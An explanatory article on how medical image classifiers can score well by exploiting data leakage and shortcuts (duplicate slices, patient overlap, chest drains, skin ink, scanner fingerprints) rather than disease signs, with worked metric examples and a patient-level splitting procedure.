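# Whether medical image classifiers learn the disease or something else, and what heat maps can show about it

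## What an image classifier learns, and why a high score can mislead

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "benign" and "malignant". Developers start with a general-purpose program, feed it thousands of images that doctors have already labelled, and let an automatic procedure adjust it until its scores agree with the labels. Nobody specifies what a tumour looks like, so the program may learn to recognise the disease, or it may learn to recognise the hospital, the scanner or a mark that a technician left on the image. Both kinds of classifier can do equally well on the usual test.

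### From scan to score

The standard design is the convolutional neural network, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The network moves a kernel, a much smaller grid of typically 3 by 3 numbers, across the image. At each position it multiplies each kernel number by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the image matches the kernel's pattern. One kernel may pick out vertical edges and another horizontal ones. Each layer of the network applies many kernels, so it produces many feature maps.

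The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps ("pooling"), commonly by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. The next layer applies its own kernels to the result. With each layer, the patterns become more complex and each value covers a wider patch of the original image. The last feature maps are therefore coarse, but they may respond to something as specific as a spiky outline. Finally, the network converts weighted sums of their values into a score between 0 and 1 for each label.

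Training finds the kernels and weights. A loss function L measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and the procedure changes every adjustable number w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times over the whole training set. Developers hold back a second set of images for choosing between versions of the model, and a third, the test set, which they ideally use only once, at the end. Newer designs such as vision transformers process the image differently but learn in much the same way.

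The formula doesn't refer to anatomy, so training gives more weight to any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, whether it comes from a tumour or from a letter in the corner of the film.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the usual reference on this problem, describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When shape and position were no longer linked, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape. (A convolutional network would have avoided this particular mistake, since it applies the same kernels everywhere in the picture.) At least three rules fitted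 the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which rule the network had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues point to the training procedure to explain why the network learns position instead of shape. With the most common loss function, learning tends to stop once the network has found a simple predictor, and the step-by-step updating also favours simple functions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the same preference in image classifiers, which often rely on background textures, colour casts or watermarks and ignore more complex features that are relevant to the task. A bigger dataset does not solve the problem if the easy cue is present throughout.

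### Slices, nodules and what a radiologist looks for

A chest X-ray is one flat picture in which ribs, heart and lungs overlap. Computed tomography (CT) produces a stack of cross-sections, called slices. The protocol of a Czech lung screening study, *Early detection of lung cancer in Czech high-risk asymptomatic individuals (ELEGANCE)*, specifies contiguous or overlapping slices no more than 1 mm apart. At 1 mm spacing, a growth 10 mm across appears in about ten neighbouring slices, each barely different from the next, and a chest 30 cm tall yields some 300 images per person. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) also produces slices. Because each patient contributes many similar images, a dataset of slices can look much larger than it is. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) traced 3,064 brain MRI slices in a widely used public collection to only 233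 patients, about 13 slices each.

A lung nodule is a small, typically round opacity, at most 30 mm across. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30% of chest CT scans show an incidental nodule. Most are harmless. Reported malignancy rates for incidental nodules range from 5% to 25% and depend heavily on who gets scanned, according to *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians* (Brims, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025).

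Radiologists judge a nodule mainly by its size, edge, density and growth. *Solitary pulmonary nodule and the surgeon* reports that the chance of malignancy rose steeply with size in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, from 1.7% for nodules of 7 to 10 mm to 11.9% for 11 to 20 mm and 41.3% for 21 to 30 mm. A spiky ("spiculated") or irregular edge raises suspicion, while a smooth round one lowers it. Calcium or fat inside a nodule usually suggests that it is benign. A part-solid nodule, which has a solid component within a hazy area, carries more risk than a fully solid one, and a purely hazy nodule carries less.

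Masci and colleagues consider growth the most important sign. A solid nodule that doubles its volume in 20 to 400 days is suspicious; faster growth suggests inflammation, and slower growth a benign lesion. The change is hard to see by eye. *Solitary pulmonary nodule and 18F-FDG PET/CT. Part 1* notes that volume rises with the cube of the diameter, so a nodule that doubles in volume widens by only 26%, from 10 mm to 12.6 mm, for example. For this reason, Brims and colleagues tell clinicians to find the oldest available scan and compare the images side by side. A classifier given a single scan cannot use this evidence, however well it has learned the other signs.

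Some of the evidence also lies outside the nodule. Emphysema, which destroys the lung's air spaces and is visible on CT, is an independent risk factor for lung cancer. A classifier that responds to it is using real medical information, but not about the nodule itself.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly. It means little without the base rate, the share of cases that have the disease. In the American screening trial more than 90% of nodules under 20 mm were benign. Take 1,000 nodules, of which 900 are benign, and answer "benign" every time:

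900 correct / 1,000 cases = 90% accuracy, with all 100 cancers missed.

A classifier therefore has to beat 90% on such data, not 50%. The same check applies when disease is the more common class. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) studied a popular collection of children's chest X-rays whose official test set is 62.5% pneumonia, so a program that always answers "pneumonia" is right 62.5% of the time. They preferred balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the classifier catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears). Always giving the same answer gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it scores 50% however common the disease is.

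Many papers report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a classifier gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and scoring every diseased patient above every healthy one gives 1.

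The main advantage of the AUROC is that it does not depend on the base rate. But it measures only how well the scores rank diseased cases above healthy ones, and a clinic also needs a threshold above which a score counts as disease. One network in the pneumonia study, VGG-16, had an AUROC of 0.957. At the threshold that Vangala and colleagues chose on separate validation data, it caught 99.6% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged about 39% of the healthy children.

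### Leakage and shortcuts

All these measures can mislead if leakage makes the test unfair or if the classifier relies on shortcuts instead of doing what its makers think it does.

Leakage means information about the test images reached the model during training, making the test score too high. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) lists three main routes: copies of one image in both the training and test data, different images of one patient in both, and use of the test data to select a model or tune its threshold. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere. Scanner settings, hospital routines and an uneven mix of patients can all create shortcuts.

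Leakage calls for a new test on a properly separated set of patients, which will show whether the classifier is good or bad. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, the classifier itself needs repair, and even a test without leakage may not reveal the problem.

A made-up case shows how. Suppose a hospital's technicians put a small marker on 90% of the scans of diseased patients and on 10% of the scans of healthy ones, perhaps because one ward uses its own machine. A classifier learns the rule "marker means disease" and nothing else. It is right about 90% of the diseased patients, who have the marker, and 90% of the healthy ones, who lack it:

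0.9 × (share diseased) + 0.9 × (share healthy) = 90% accuracy at any base rate.

The AUROC is also 0.90. Testing on patients who played no part in training changes nothing, because the same technicians marked their scans too. Now move the classifier to a second hospital where half the patients are diseased and the marker has no relation to disease. If a share m of all scans carries it, the rule is right about m of the diseased patients and 1 − m of the healthy ones:

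0.5 × m + 0.5 × (1 − m) = 50%.

That is no better than chance, even though the classifier had scored 90%. By contrast, a classifier that has only memorised its training patients scores well when the test set includes image slices from those patients, but its score collapses as soon as the developers test it on new patients from the same hospital.

Real datasets can closely resemble the made-up one. In the pneumonia study, Vangala and colleagues trained a program on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training data and 0.496 on the official test set. Some published studies of this collection pool all the images and split them again at random, which could carry the link between file properties and diagnosis into the new test set.

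The brain MRI audit distinguishes the two faults more clearly. Vangala and colleagues found that 460 of the 1,600 official test images in one collection had a near-twin in the training set, which is leakage. When they removed those images and retested nine network designs, balanced accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. But file properties alone separated tumour from no tumour with a score of 0.959, because the collection merges several sources with different mixes of diagnoses. Removing duplicates or separating patients does not remove this link between file properties and diagnosis.

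This does not prove that the nine networks used the link. They received only the pixels, not the file properties, and the pixels may or may not carry similar traces of the source. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) stress that a misleading correlation can exist in the data, and even be encoded in a network's internal values, without the prediction depending on it. Showing dependence requires changing the cue, or breaking its link with the label, and checking whether the output changes.

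The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), which found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields, uses the word for almost any spurious link that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. Its examples include features that a model should not have, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure, and a pneumonia classifier that failed at a second hospital because the images differed there. Many shortcuts count as leakage under that definition. The narrower sense is more useful to someone building a classifier, because splitting the data again fixes leakage in that sense but leaves shortcuts in place.

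It can also be unclear what counts as a shortcut. Technicians take portable X-rays at the bedside of patients too ill to get up, so the word PORTABLE on an image is associated with serious disease, probably in most hospitals. A classifier that relies on the word might stay accurate on patients from other hospitals, but it would be of little use to the doctor, who ordered the portable X-ray and already knows that the patient is very ill.

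Accuracy and AUROC don't show which parts of an image a classifier relied on, so researchers turned to heat maps, coloured overlays that estimate how much each part of an image influenced the output. Heat on the lesion seems reassuring. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows several chest X-rays with heat on a label or at the edge of the frame, which seems like a warning.

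## Separating patients before training

A test score shows how well a classifier will do on new patients only if none of the test patients were in the training set. Medical datasets usually hold many images per person, and developers often divide the images at random. This image-level split puts the same people in both the training set and the test set. A patient-level split keeps all of a person's images in the same set. On one collection of Parkinson's disease scans, accuracy fell from about 95% with an image-level split to 48% with a patient-level split, which is no better than chance.

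### How a network comes to recognise the patient

Suppose a developer has chest CT scans of 100 patients, 300 slices each, and wants to tell malignant nodules from benign ones. Every slice inherits the diagnosis of its patient. The developer sends a random 80% of the slices to the training set. For a given test slice, the slices directly above and below it each have an 80% chance of landing in the training set, so the chance that both are missing from it is

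0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

The other 96% of test slices each have an adjacent slice from the same patient in the training set, a millimetre away and with the same label.

Training lowers the loss using whatever features work. Signs of malignancy are subtle and differ between patients, while the shape of one patient's spine and ribs is much easier to pick up and appears with the same label in about 240 training slices. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) adds scanner noise, head position, motion and traces of the processing software to the features that can identify a patient. Once the network has linked this spine to "malignant", it labels the same patient's test slice "malignant", which counts as a correct diagnosis in the test score. It has no such link for a new patient, so it has to rely on whatever it learned about nodules, which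 may be nothing.

Networks can recognize individual patients from their scans. Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, took heart MRI scans of 45 people in four groups (two kinds of heart failure, a thickened left ventricle, and healthy) and trained a standard convolutional network on a random 90% of the images. It misclassified 2.1% of the remaining images. When they trained the network to identify the patient instead, its error rate was only 1.5%, even though it had to choose among 45 people rather than four groups.

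When the test images came from patients absent from the training set, the error rose from 2.1% to 46.8% for disease group and from 1.0% to 16.0% for the patient's sex. These figures are rough because each patient-separated test set held only one patient per class, so the disease result comes from four hearts. Glavaški and Velicki also ran nine network designs on a more uniform set of images from two groups, again with one test patient from each. Without augmentation, errors ranged from 14% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

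They also drew heat maps for the images that the network got most badly wrong. The heat always lay on structures around the heart, never on the heart itself. That fits the idea that the network had learned each patient's general anatomy. But the maps cover only the worst failures, so they don't show what the network used when it was right.

### How much the score rises

The best-known measurement comes from Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. They used brain scans from equal numbers of healthy controls and people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, and kept the eight most informative slices per person. They trained three networks on each dataset twice, once with a slice-level split and once with a patient-level split. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the three networks.

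| Dataset | People | Patient-level split | Slice-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 67% | 97% |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 68% | 96% |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 48% | 95% |
| Versilia (Parkinson's) | 34 | 49% | 95% |
| Small samples of OASIS | 34 | 55% | 99% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 51% | 95% |

Yagis and colleagues reported inflation of 29 to 55 percentage points on the four main datasets. The 55-point figure comes from one network on the 34-person Versilia dataset, where the average across the three networks was 46 points.

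The Parkinson's rows are the most troubling, because the networks had learned nothing useful about the disease, yet a slice-level test would still have supported a paper reporting 95% accuracy. A classifier also deserves suspicion when it improves with fewer patients to learn from, as happened with OASIS. Cutting the data from 200 people to 34 lowered the score when patients were separated before training, as one would expect, but raised it when slices from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, presumably because 34 people are easier to memorise than 200.

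The gap would probably be smaller with better-trained networks. Several of the networks tested scored 100% on their training data, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that less overfitting might have raised the patient-level scores.

Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, repeated the comparison for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan tissue such as the retina in such fine detail that neighbouring slices often look very similar. They reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP and TN for the diseased and healthy cases that the classifier gets right, FP for healthy cases it calls diseased, and FN for diseased cases it misses,

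MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect classifier scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy cases and 90 of each classified correctly, the MCC is (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.8. A classifier that gives every case the same label scores 0 by convention, however common that label is.

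Tampu and colleagues trained one small network, with ten rounds of five-fold testing for each split. The MCC was between 0.07 and 0.43 higher with an image-level split than with a patient-level one. The largest gap was on a retina dataset of 45 people, where the MCC was 0.85 with the image-level split and 0.43 with the patient-level split (accuracy 90% and 60%). On a breast tissue dataset, also of 45 people, the MCCs were 0.96 and 0.88. The breast dataset has far more images per person, so the number of near-identical slices can't be the whole explanation. Tampu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task matters, because memorising patients helps little when a network can already do the task without it.

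Results from pathology support this. Pathology slides are so large that developers cut them into tiles, and *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) compared splitting the data by tile with splitting it by patient. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.998 either way for recognising which organ a tile came from. Separating the patients lowered the MCC from 0.988 to 0.801 for telling benign from malignant breast tumours, and from 0.922 to 0.541 for telling apart eight subtypes of breast tumour.

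Leakage can also hide real progress. When Bussola and colleagues pretrained their network on slides of other tissues, its MCC for distinguishing benign from malignant rose from 0.801 to 0.948 in the patient-level test. In the tile-level test, the MCC was already 0.988, which left almost no room for improvement.

### Why random labels give the cleanest proof

*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) describes a careful comparison of two splits, in which both have the same number of images and the same mix of classes in every fold. Even so, the two splits train and test the network on different images, so the gap between their results is not purely an effect of recognising patients.

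The last row of the table above removes this doubt. Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people in the OASIS set a random label, "patient" or "healthy", and kept it on all of that person's slices. Because the labels had nothing to do with disease, a network could beat chance on a test slice only if it had seen the same person in training and linked that person to the label. The three networks scored 94% to 96% with the slice-level split and about 50%, as expected from guessing, with the patient-level split.

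Bussola and colleagues found a weaker version of the same result. When they shuffled the labels in a task classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant, the MCC was 0.354 with the tile-level split and −0.065 with the patient-level split.

This check takes one more training run. All images of a person must share one random label, and the test must use that same label. Tampu and colleagues trained a network on random labels but scored it against the true ones, and their result was inconclusive (p = 0.071 for the split with known overlap, and much larger for the others). Under that design, even a network that had memorized every patient would score near zero, so the result provides little evidence for or against leakage.

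The check shows that a split lets the network score by recognising patients, but not how much of its score on the real labels came from doing so. With real labels, the network may also have used signs of the disease.

### Other routes into the test set

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. The imaging examples in this table are illustrations.

| Type | Example in imaging |
|---|---|
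| No test set | Scoring the network on its training images |
| Processing fitted to all the data | Balancing a rare class with extra copies before the split |
| Feature selection on all the data | Using test patients to choose which measurements to keep |
| Duplicates | The same scan in training and test |
| Illegitimate features | A treatment device or skin marking that gives away the diagnosis |
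| Temporal leakage | Predicting future disease with training data that postdate the test data |
| Dependence between training and test samples | Slices, visits or both eyes of one patient on both sides |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out borderline cases |

No new split of the data removes illegitimate features or sampling bias. The other six problems depend on how developers divide the data and the order in which they work.

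**Augmented copies.** Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding rotated, flipped or zoomed copies of each image. If they do so before the split, copies of one image scatter across the sets. Say each slice exists in five rotated copies and a random 64% of all copies go to training. A copy in the test set has four siblings, and each of them misses the training set with probability 0.36. The chance that all four miss it is

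0.36⁴ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

About 98% of test copies have at least one other rotated copy of the same slice in the training set. If we also count the five copies of each of the two neighbouring slices, the chance that none of the 14 related images is in the training set falls to 0.36¹⁴, less than one in a million.

ADNI, a long-running Alzheimer's study, scans the same people repeatedly. Splitting the data by scan could put one person's visits in both the training and test sets, so Yagis and colleagues kept only each person's first visit. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) describes the same problem with photographs of the retina, where a random split can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set.

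**Duplicates in public collections.** In February 2026 the curator of a popular brain tumour collection released a second version and described it as free of duplicates. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, found copies of 757 of the 1,600 test images in the training set. When they also searched for mirrored and rotated copies, the number rose to 1,269, or 79%. Many slices appear both the right way round and mirrored, and an ordinary duplicate search misses such pairs. By matching images to an older collection that lists its patients, they also found that 915 of the 917 test images from that source came from patients who also had images in the training set. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images had neither a copy in the training set nor a patient known to be in it.

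In the result described in the previous section, Vangala and colleagues removed 460 near-duplicates from the same test set, and balanced accuracy changed by less than one point. But Duong and colleagues found that at least 1,053 of the 1,140 remaining images still had a copy, or another image of the same patient, in the training set, so both tests were leaky. When Duong and colleagues retrained their own models with patients and mirrored copies properly grouped, accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than when they had grouped only duplicates.

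Training and test sets from differently named collections can also contain the same patients. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced patient codes through collections used to train and test models that answer questions about pathology slides. Most of these collections draw on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Every patient in the WSI-VQA test set also appeared in the WSI-Bench training set, which also contained 83% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set.

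With thousands of possible measurements and a few dozen patients, some measurements will separate the sick from the healthy by chance. If researchers pick the best ones using all the patients, including those in the test set, the test will overstate the classifier's accuracy. Yagis and colleagues suspect this happened in an autism study that had 37 participants and reported 91.9% accuracy.

Choosing the model with the best test score also inflates that score. If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on the same 100 independent cases, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 will score around 87% on average if their errors are independent. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

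### A splitting procedure

The order of the steps does most of the work.

1. **Find the copies.** Compare every image with every other, including mirrored and rotated versions. Delete exact copies, and check any pair whose labels disagree.
2. **Build groups.** Put all images of one patient in one group: every slice, visit, eye and tile. If two groups share a copy, merge them.
3. **Split the groups.** Assign whole groups at random to training, validation and test sets, keeping the mix of diagnoses similar. Record the random seed, and confirm that no patient code appears in two sets.
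4. **Process and augment.** Compute brightness scaling, feature selection and class balancing from the training set alone, then apply the fixed scaling and selection to the other sets. Make rotated or flipped copies of training images only.
5. **Tune on the validation set.** Choose the model, its settings and the decision threshold there.
6. **Open the test set once.** Report that score, with a margin of error that treats patients as the unit, since ten slices of one person are not ten independent cases.

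A quality guideline for research on measurements taken from medical images also recommends splitting the data by patient before any processing, under the item *Proper data partitioning process*. The search for duplicate images has to come before the split, because it shows which images belong together.

For the first step, Duong and colleagues reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and looked for pairs that differed in at most 8 bits under any of eight rotations and reflections. They then checked each pair by comparing thumbnails. All 130 accepted pairs that they inspected were real copies or slices of the same examination. So were most of the 40 rejected pairs, so the search misses related images more often than it wrongly matches unrelated ones. Finding no matches is therefore weaker evidence that patients have been separated than a list of patient codes is.

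#### When patients are few

With 34 patients, a 20% test set holds seven people, and one unusual person can change the result a lot. Grouped cross-validation uses the data better. The developer divides the patients into, say, five groups, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once. Every patient then gets one prediction from a model trained without that patient's data.

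The developer still needs data for tuning the settings. Nested cross-validation, which Yagis and colleagues used, divides the training patients again in each round and uses those inner divisions for tuning, so the outer test group stays untouched. At both levels, all of a patient's images must stay in the same group. Even with ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, Bussola and colleagues got inflated scores when they split the data by tile rather than by patient.

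Cross-validation doesn't add patients, however. If a classifier gets 75% of 34 people right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 15 points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere between 60% and 90%.

#### When the dataset does not name its patients

Researchers sometimes don't use the patient information in a dataset when they split it. In a malaria dataset of 27,558 blood cells from about 200 patient slides, every file name contains the slide's code, but *MalariaNet* reports that researchers usually split the dataset cell by cell.

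Other datasets have no codes showing which images come from the same patient. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses one such public set, with 1,224 tissue images from 230 patients, an average of more than five per patient. The paper states that a patient-level split is impossible and searches the pixels for duplicates instead. Where codes are missing, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) groups near-identical images and keeps each group on one side of the split. Two dissimilar images of one patient can still end up on opposite sides, so a further analysis drops the test images that most resemble any training image. These measures reduce leakage by an unknown amount, so a score obtained this way is best read as an upper estimate.

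### How common leakage still is

Yagis and colleagues listed nine earlier studies of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment that had clear leakage and reported accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. A review from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit* cites, found possible leakage in more than half of the Alzheimer's papers it surveyed.

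More recent surveys disagree, mostly because they cover different fields. Young and colleagues reviewed 44 Alzheimer's studies and graded each by its risk of leakage:

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Mean reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 78.5% |
| Moderate or unclear | 11 | 91.3% |
| High | 6 | 97.1% |

The studies differ in patients and methods, so leakage may not explain the whole gradient, but the gradient is in the direction expected from the experiments. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The 2016–2019 figure comes from only three studies, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

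*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a 2026 review, is more reassuring. It rates 85 of 91 studies as low-risk, though it had to rely on what the papers reported about their own splits. In dentistry, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, also from 2026, found that only four of 16 publications on bone loss around the teeth confirmed a patient-level split. Vangala and colleagues found that every published split of the brain tumour benchmark they audited was image-level.

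Researchers seem to separate patients more reliably when the dataset comes with patient codes, as ADNI does, than when they download a folder of loose images. A ready-made split can also put the same patient in both sets. Tampu and colleagues found that 92% of the test images in version 2 of a widely used retina collection came from people who were also in its training set. Version 3 fixed this, but two published studies then trained on version 2 and tested on version 3, and reported accuracies of 99.6% and 99.8%.

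Readers can't always confirm leakage from a published paper. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes an attempt to replicate a classifier with a published accuracy of up to 99.99%. The replication fell far short of that with a patient-level split and came much closer with a slice-level split, where its best result was 89.9%. Leakage is the obvious explanation for the original accuracy, but the replication doesn't prove it.

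A paper should state explicitly that no patient appears in two sets, and the lack of such a statement is a warning. Even when the statement is correct, the sets may overlap in other ways. WSI-VQA's training and test sets have no patient in common, but Zhang and colleagues found that every hospital in the test set had also supplied training slides, so a network could still score better by recognizing a hospital's staining and scanner.

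## Looking for clues other than the disease

Separating patients between the training and test sets doesn't remove shortcuts such as signs of a particular scanner, a tube in the chest or ink on the skin. To find these shortcuts, a developer lists the features that might correlate with the label, counts how often each one appears in diseased and healthy patients, and tests whether the classifier relies on it. The developer can do the counting before training a model.

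### Traces of treatment

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a plastic tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier can easily use the drain to predict the label "pneumothorax", but that prediction is useless because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases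 with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern with a network trained on a different collection, CheXpert. Each test set held 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. The sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax images that showed a drain. The table gives the AUROC after training on 24,000 images.

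| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 (the first study's collection) |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

On CheXpert, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows only slightly, from 10 points to 8.

These gaps are strong evidence but not proof, because patients with and without drains differ in other ways. For instance, a large pneumothorax is easier to see with or without a tube. It would help to also test the classifier on patients who still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded. If it still labeled those images as pneumothorax, the tube would be the likely reason.

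### Marks left by staff

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink, then made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked images. They ran all three sets through a classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe.

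| Images | Melanomas caught | Harmless moles cleared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Because the same moles were compared with and without ink, this is much better evidence that ink caused the errors than a comparison between different patients would be. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training data. Cropping the images worked better than never applying ink, which suggests either that something else around the mole had also misled the classifier or that the classifier does better when the mole fills the frame.

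The same check is worth running on rulers beside moles, letters that mark the left or right side of the body, crosses that sonographers place to measure a lump, and monitoring electrodes on chest CT. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mention preliminary results in which a mammogram classifier performed worse without the text that names the view.

### Equipment and processing

Scanners can leave unnoticed traces in their images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The study used calf images of 142 healthy people and 153 people with peripheral artery disease, each taken on one of two machines of the same model. Even after the researchers corrected for broken sensors and known noise patterns,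 a network could tell which machine had taken an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. It still reached 0.98 when given only a 3-by-3 mm patch, about 1% of the image.

The researchers then selected training images so that disease went with one machine. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, φ. If half the people are diseased and each machine scanned half of them, the size of φ is simply the difference between the machines in the share of diseased people:

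75% on one machine − 25% on the other = 0.5.

A disease classifier trained at this level did well on test sets with the same link, but steadily worse as the link weakened and then reversed. A classifier trained without the link performed about equally on all of them. Some bias was already visible at 0.25, or 62.5% against 37.5%, an imbalance that could easily arise when two hospitals pool their patients. Bender and colleagues point out that the disease was hard to detect (AUROC about 0.77) while the machine was easy to identify, which made the classifier more likely to rely on the machine. The two machines were also different versions of the model, so images from identical machines might differ less.

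An experiment at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, shows how much a network can extract from such traces. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether people ate refried beans or drank beer, though neither habit is visible in a knee. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied partly on differences between clinics and X-ray machines. Anatomy may also have helped them predict beer drinking, since men tend to drink more beer and have larger knees.

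File properties can also reveal the label, as they did in the pneumonia and brain tumour collections. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) reports the same problem in public mammogram collections. It tests one of them by giving a classifier only the width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio of each image.

### Patient traits

Age, sex and race can also become shortcuts, and developers can't assume that a network won't detect them. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. (Other papers usually cite the 2022 journal version as Gichoya and colleagues.) The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 on data from the hospital they were trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on data from other hospitals. Obvious explanations accounted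 for little of this performance. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.55, and predicting it from disease labels alone gave at most 0.61.

The same study froze a network trained only to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's features. The AUROC was 0.86. So the network had picked up information about race, though this doesn't show that it used the information for diagnosis.

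Age is harder to judge as a clue than race, because age does change the risk of many diseases. A classifier may be right to give some weight to age in a population like the one it was trained on, but still miss the disease in unusually young patients.

### Who gets scanned and why

How a hospital scans patients depends partly on their symptoms. Someone who has fallen and can't stand may get an urgent X-ray on the emergency department's machine, while someone with a sore hip waits for an appointment on another. The machine used can then help predict whether a patient has a fracture.

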